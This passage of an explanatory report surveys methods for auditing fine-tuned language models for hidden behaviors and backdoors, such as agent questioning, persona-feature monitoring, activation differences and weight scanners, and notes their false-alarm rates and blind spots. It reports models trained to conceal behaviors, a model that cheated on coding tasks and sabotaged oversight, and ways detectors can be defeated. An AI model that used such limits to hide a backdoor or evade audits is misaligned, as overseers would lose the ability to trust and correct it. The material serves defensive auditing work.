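The tests must be independent, and often they aren't. Suppose a tester asks 10 questions 30 times each, and the model always responds well to some questions and often badly to others. The effective sample size is then closer to 10 than to 300, and up to 26% of questions could be the kind that often get bad answers. Asking new questions is therefore more informative than repeating old ones, as in the agent experiment. Imperfect grading also raises the bound, from 1% to 1.25% for 300 tests if the grader recognizes only 80% of bad answers.

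More importantly, the bound applies only to the kind of prompt tested. Three thousand clean answers to general questions don't show how the model responds to a ticket header. A report should therefore state which prompts the bound covers, for example "below 1% for everyday questions with the subcontractor's header".

### Having another model ask the questions

When the data review offers no leads, a reviewer can have an AI agent question the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or inventing citations, and had been further trained not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior.

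With ordinary chat, one of the ten guesses was right 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that examined the model's internal activity did worse than this one, and some did worse than chat alone. The improvement came mostly from models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. For models that had learned from example conversations, which is closer to ordinary fine-tuning, the gain was modest and largely disappeared after the stronger training against admitting the behavior.

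Several of these behaviors show up in ordinary answers, so the success rates are weak evidence that testing would find backdoors with rare triggers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops* (2026) addresses those backdoors more directly. It tested black-box detection on six fine-tuned open models by feeding each model's output back to it as the next prompt. A trigger surfaced in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the testers repeated the same prompt. The method's highest rate on a single model was 7.0%, but on one model neither method found a trigger.

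Clean models produced 2 false alarms in 1,185 rounds, or 0.17% per round. If false alarms are equally likely in every round, a 200-round test of a clean model has about a 29% chance of producing at least one. A surprising output is therefore a reason to try the suspected trigger on new prompts, not to reject the model.

### Persona features as a monitor

A developer can also look inside the model for changes that its answers don't yet show. One candidate for monitoring is the "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues found, because its activity rose at 5% bad data, when the misalignment score had not yet risen. To monitor it, a developer runs a fixed set of prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and compares the feature's average activity.

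Among the models that the team had fine-tuned on correct or incorrect data, the change in this one feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others, even with a single prompt. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, so the feature had pointed to a real problem that the main test missed. Nobody has shown that the rise in the model with 5% bad data meant harmful behavior, so a developer should treat a rise as a reason for more testing.

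Watching one feature may not be enough. Obviously wrong advice also activated features related to sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice activated one related to understatement.

Wang and colleagues point out that their case was fairly easy because they already knew the misbehavior, had questions that elicited it, and compared models before and after a short, narrow fine-tuning. To partly address their reliance on knowing the misbehavior, they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment questions. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100 of 2.1 million. But a developer would have to interpret the whole list, and the team doesn't know how well anyone could identify the relevant features without knowing the misbehavior in advance.

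### Traces of fine-tuning in a model's activity

Another method tries to work out what a model's fine-tuning data was about. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (October 2025) ran 10,000 ordinary web texts, all unrelated to the fine-tuning, through models before and after fine-tuning. They recorded the middle layer's activations for the first five tokens of each text and averaged the difference between the two versions of each model.

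They interpret this average difference in two ways. They convert it into the words the model associates with it, and they add an amplified version of it to the fine-tuned model's activity while the model answers ordinary prompts. With the amplified difference added, a model trained on risky financial advice started recommending high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. The method also worked on a model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers.

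The team gave this activity data to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to identify the purpose of the fine-tuning in 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. With five questions to each model, the agent identified the broad purpose for 91% of them. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the activity data scored well on specific details for only 30% of models.

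This seems to contradict *AuditBench*, where internal tools did worse than the best prompting. But the two studies tested different tools, and 20 of the 33 models here had learned false facts from synthetic documents. *AuditBench* found that models trained on such documents were the easiest to audit, and that internal tools were more useful on them than on the other models.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting that occurs because every example in a narrow set shares a theme. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agents no longer reliably identified the purpose of the fine-tuning. Broad chat training left few or no traces, and more realistic training on a specialist subject left some.

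The method is therefore most useful to a reviewer when a customer has fine-tuned a model on only one small set. It is much less useful for a small batch inside a large mixture, where bad behavior can also be limited to prompts that contain a certain cue. Such a batch may have changed the model even if the method finds no trace of it.

### Scanning open-weight models for backdoors

Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, and several groups have built scanners that look for backdoors in them. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize their poisoned examples. It has four steps:

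1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Some of the text that comes out will be training examples.
2. Find pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. Score each piece as a possible trigger. The model tends to process a real trigger separately from the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes more predictable and very different from normal.
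4. Add the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and check whether the answers change sharply.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed response, and 5 of 6 with a backdoor that produced insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but by the same zero-failure bound, its false alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

That uncertainty matters a lot when backdoors are rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 downloaded models have a backdoor of the first kind. The scanner would catch about 9 of them. With no false alarms, every flagged model would have a backdoor. At a false alarm rate of 21%, the scanner would also flag about 200 clean models, so about 4% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

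The tests of the scanner covered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and backdoors planted during fine-tuning with a fixed trigger phrase. They did not include triggers that vary or depend on context. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the backdoor always produces the same response, may miss other types of backdoor, and should be used alongside other defenses. Nobody has shown that it would find a backdoor planted by a few hundred pretraining documents, which a model may not have memorized. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorization in their own backdoored model.

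One method is better suited to backdoors that respond to a topic or tone. Testers train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't activate the backdoor, so the clean model doesn't learn it. The testers then run both models on a wide range of other prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models' activity differs.

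In tests on eight backdoored models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, prompts that activated the backdoor stood out by at least 7 standard deviations in every model. A tester wouldn't have those prompts, but related ones stood out too. One backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for a particular fictional series, and prompts that only mentioned the series scored 6 standard deviations above normal, so a tester would know where to look. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. The method gives little help in finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, because such a string has no related topics. It also only ranks prompts, so a person still has to decide whether the highest-ranked ones show a backdoor.

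Working out the trigger from such hints is still hard. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers defined by meaning when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Khilar's method measures how strongly the changes in a suspect model's weights act on each token in the vocabulary, without running the model. It then compares the results with those from a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model. The highest-ranked token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, all in models with fewer than 400 million parameters. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. It also flagged 2 of 6 clean models trained with different settings. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes reduced this to 0 of 6, but with so few models tested, the false alarm rate could still be as high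 as 39%.

A US intelligence research program spent several years on backdoor detectors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), found that examining weights works best on small models and much less well on large, complex ones. Clean models can also learn accidental shortcuts that resemble backdoors, which causes false alarms. The program did not cover models with more than about 7 billion parameters.

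Reese and colleagues also describe a test on weaker backdoors. Four detectors had perfect scores on language models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, results varied widely, and the worst were close to random guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors had made little difference. The result is still a warning, because even an unreliable backdoor can be dangerous. For example, the ordinary-text trigger in the largest agent built by Hu and colleagues worked in about half of single tries. Reviewers should ask how strong the backdoors were in any test of a scanner.

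### Which tests an outside validator can run

The choice of test depends mainly on what the developer will share.

| Test | Access needed | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts | Outputs, and a description of the data's distinctive features | Effects tied to a known subset |
| Questioning by an agent | Outputs; the best tool also needs plain-text continuation | Behaviors that appear fairly often |
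| Persona features | Internal activity before and after fine-tuning, and a trained sparse autoencoder | Known kinds of misconduct |
| Activity differences | Weights before and after fine-tuning | Narrow sets trained on their own |
| Imitation by a clean model | Weights, a clean reference model and enough compute to fine-tune it | Triggers based on topic or tone |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | Fixed phrases with fixed responses |
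| Khilar's weight comparison | Weights, the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | Fixed phrases in small models |

A bank that buys access to a proprietary model through an API can run the first two tests itself, though an ordinary chat service won't offer plain-text continuation. Testing with matched prompts requires the least access to the model, but it also requires information about the training data. A developer who won't release any training examples can still tell the validator which templates, tags and topics distinguish each small subset.

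An outside validator can run most of the other tests on an open-weight model, but often lacks the version from before fine-tuning, which the publisher may not have released or even identified.

Only the developer, or someone working inside the company, can run the internal tests on a proprietary model, so the validator should ask for the results on known cases as well as on the product. To create such cases, the developer can plant a harmless backdoor in one copy of the model, leave another copy clean, and give both to the testing team without saying which is which. If the team can't tell them apart, its failure to find a backdoor in the product is very weak evidence that there isn't one.
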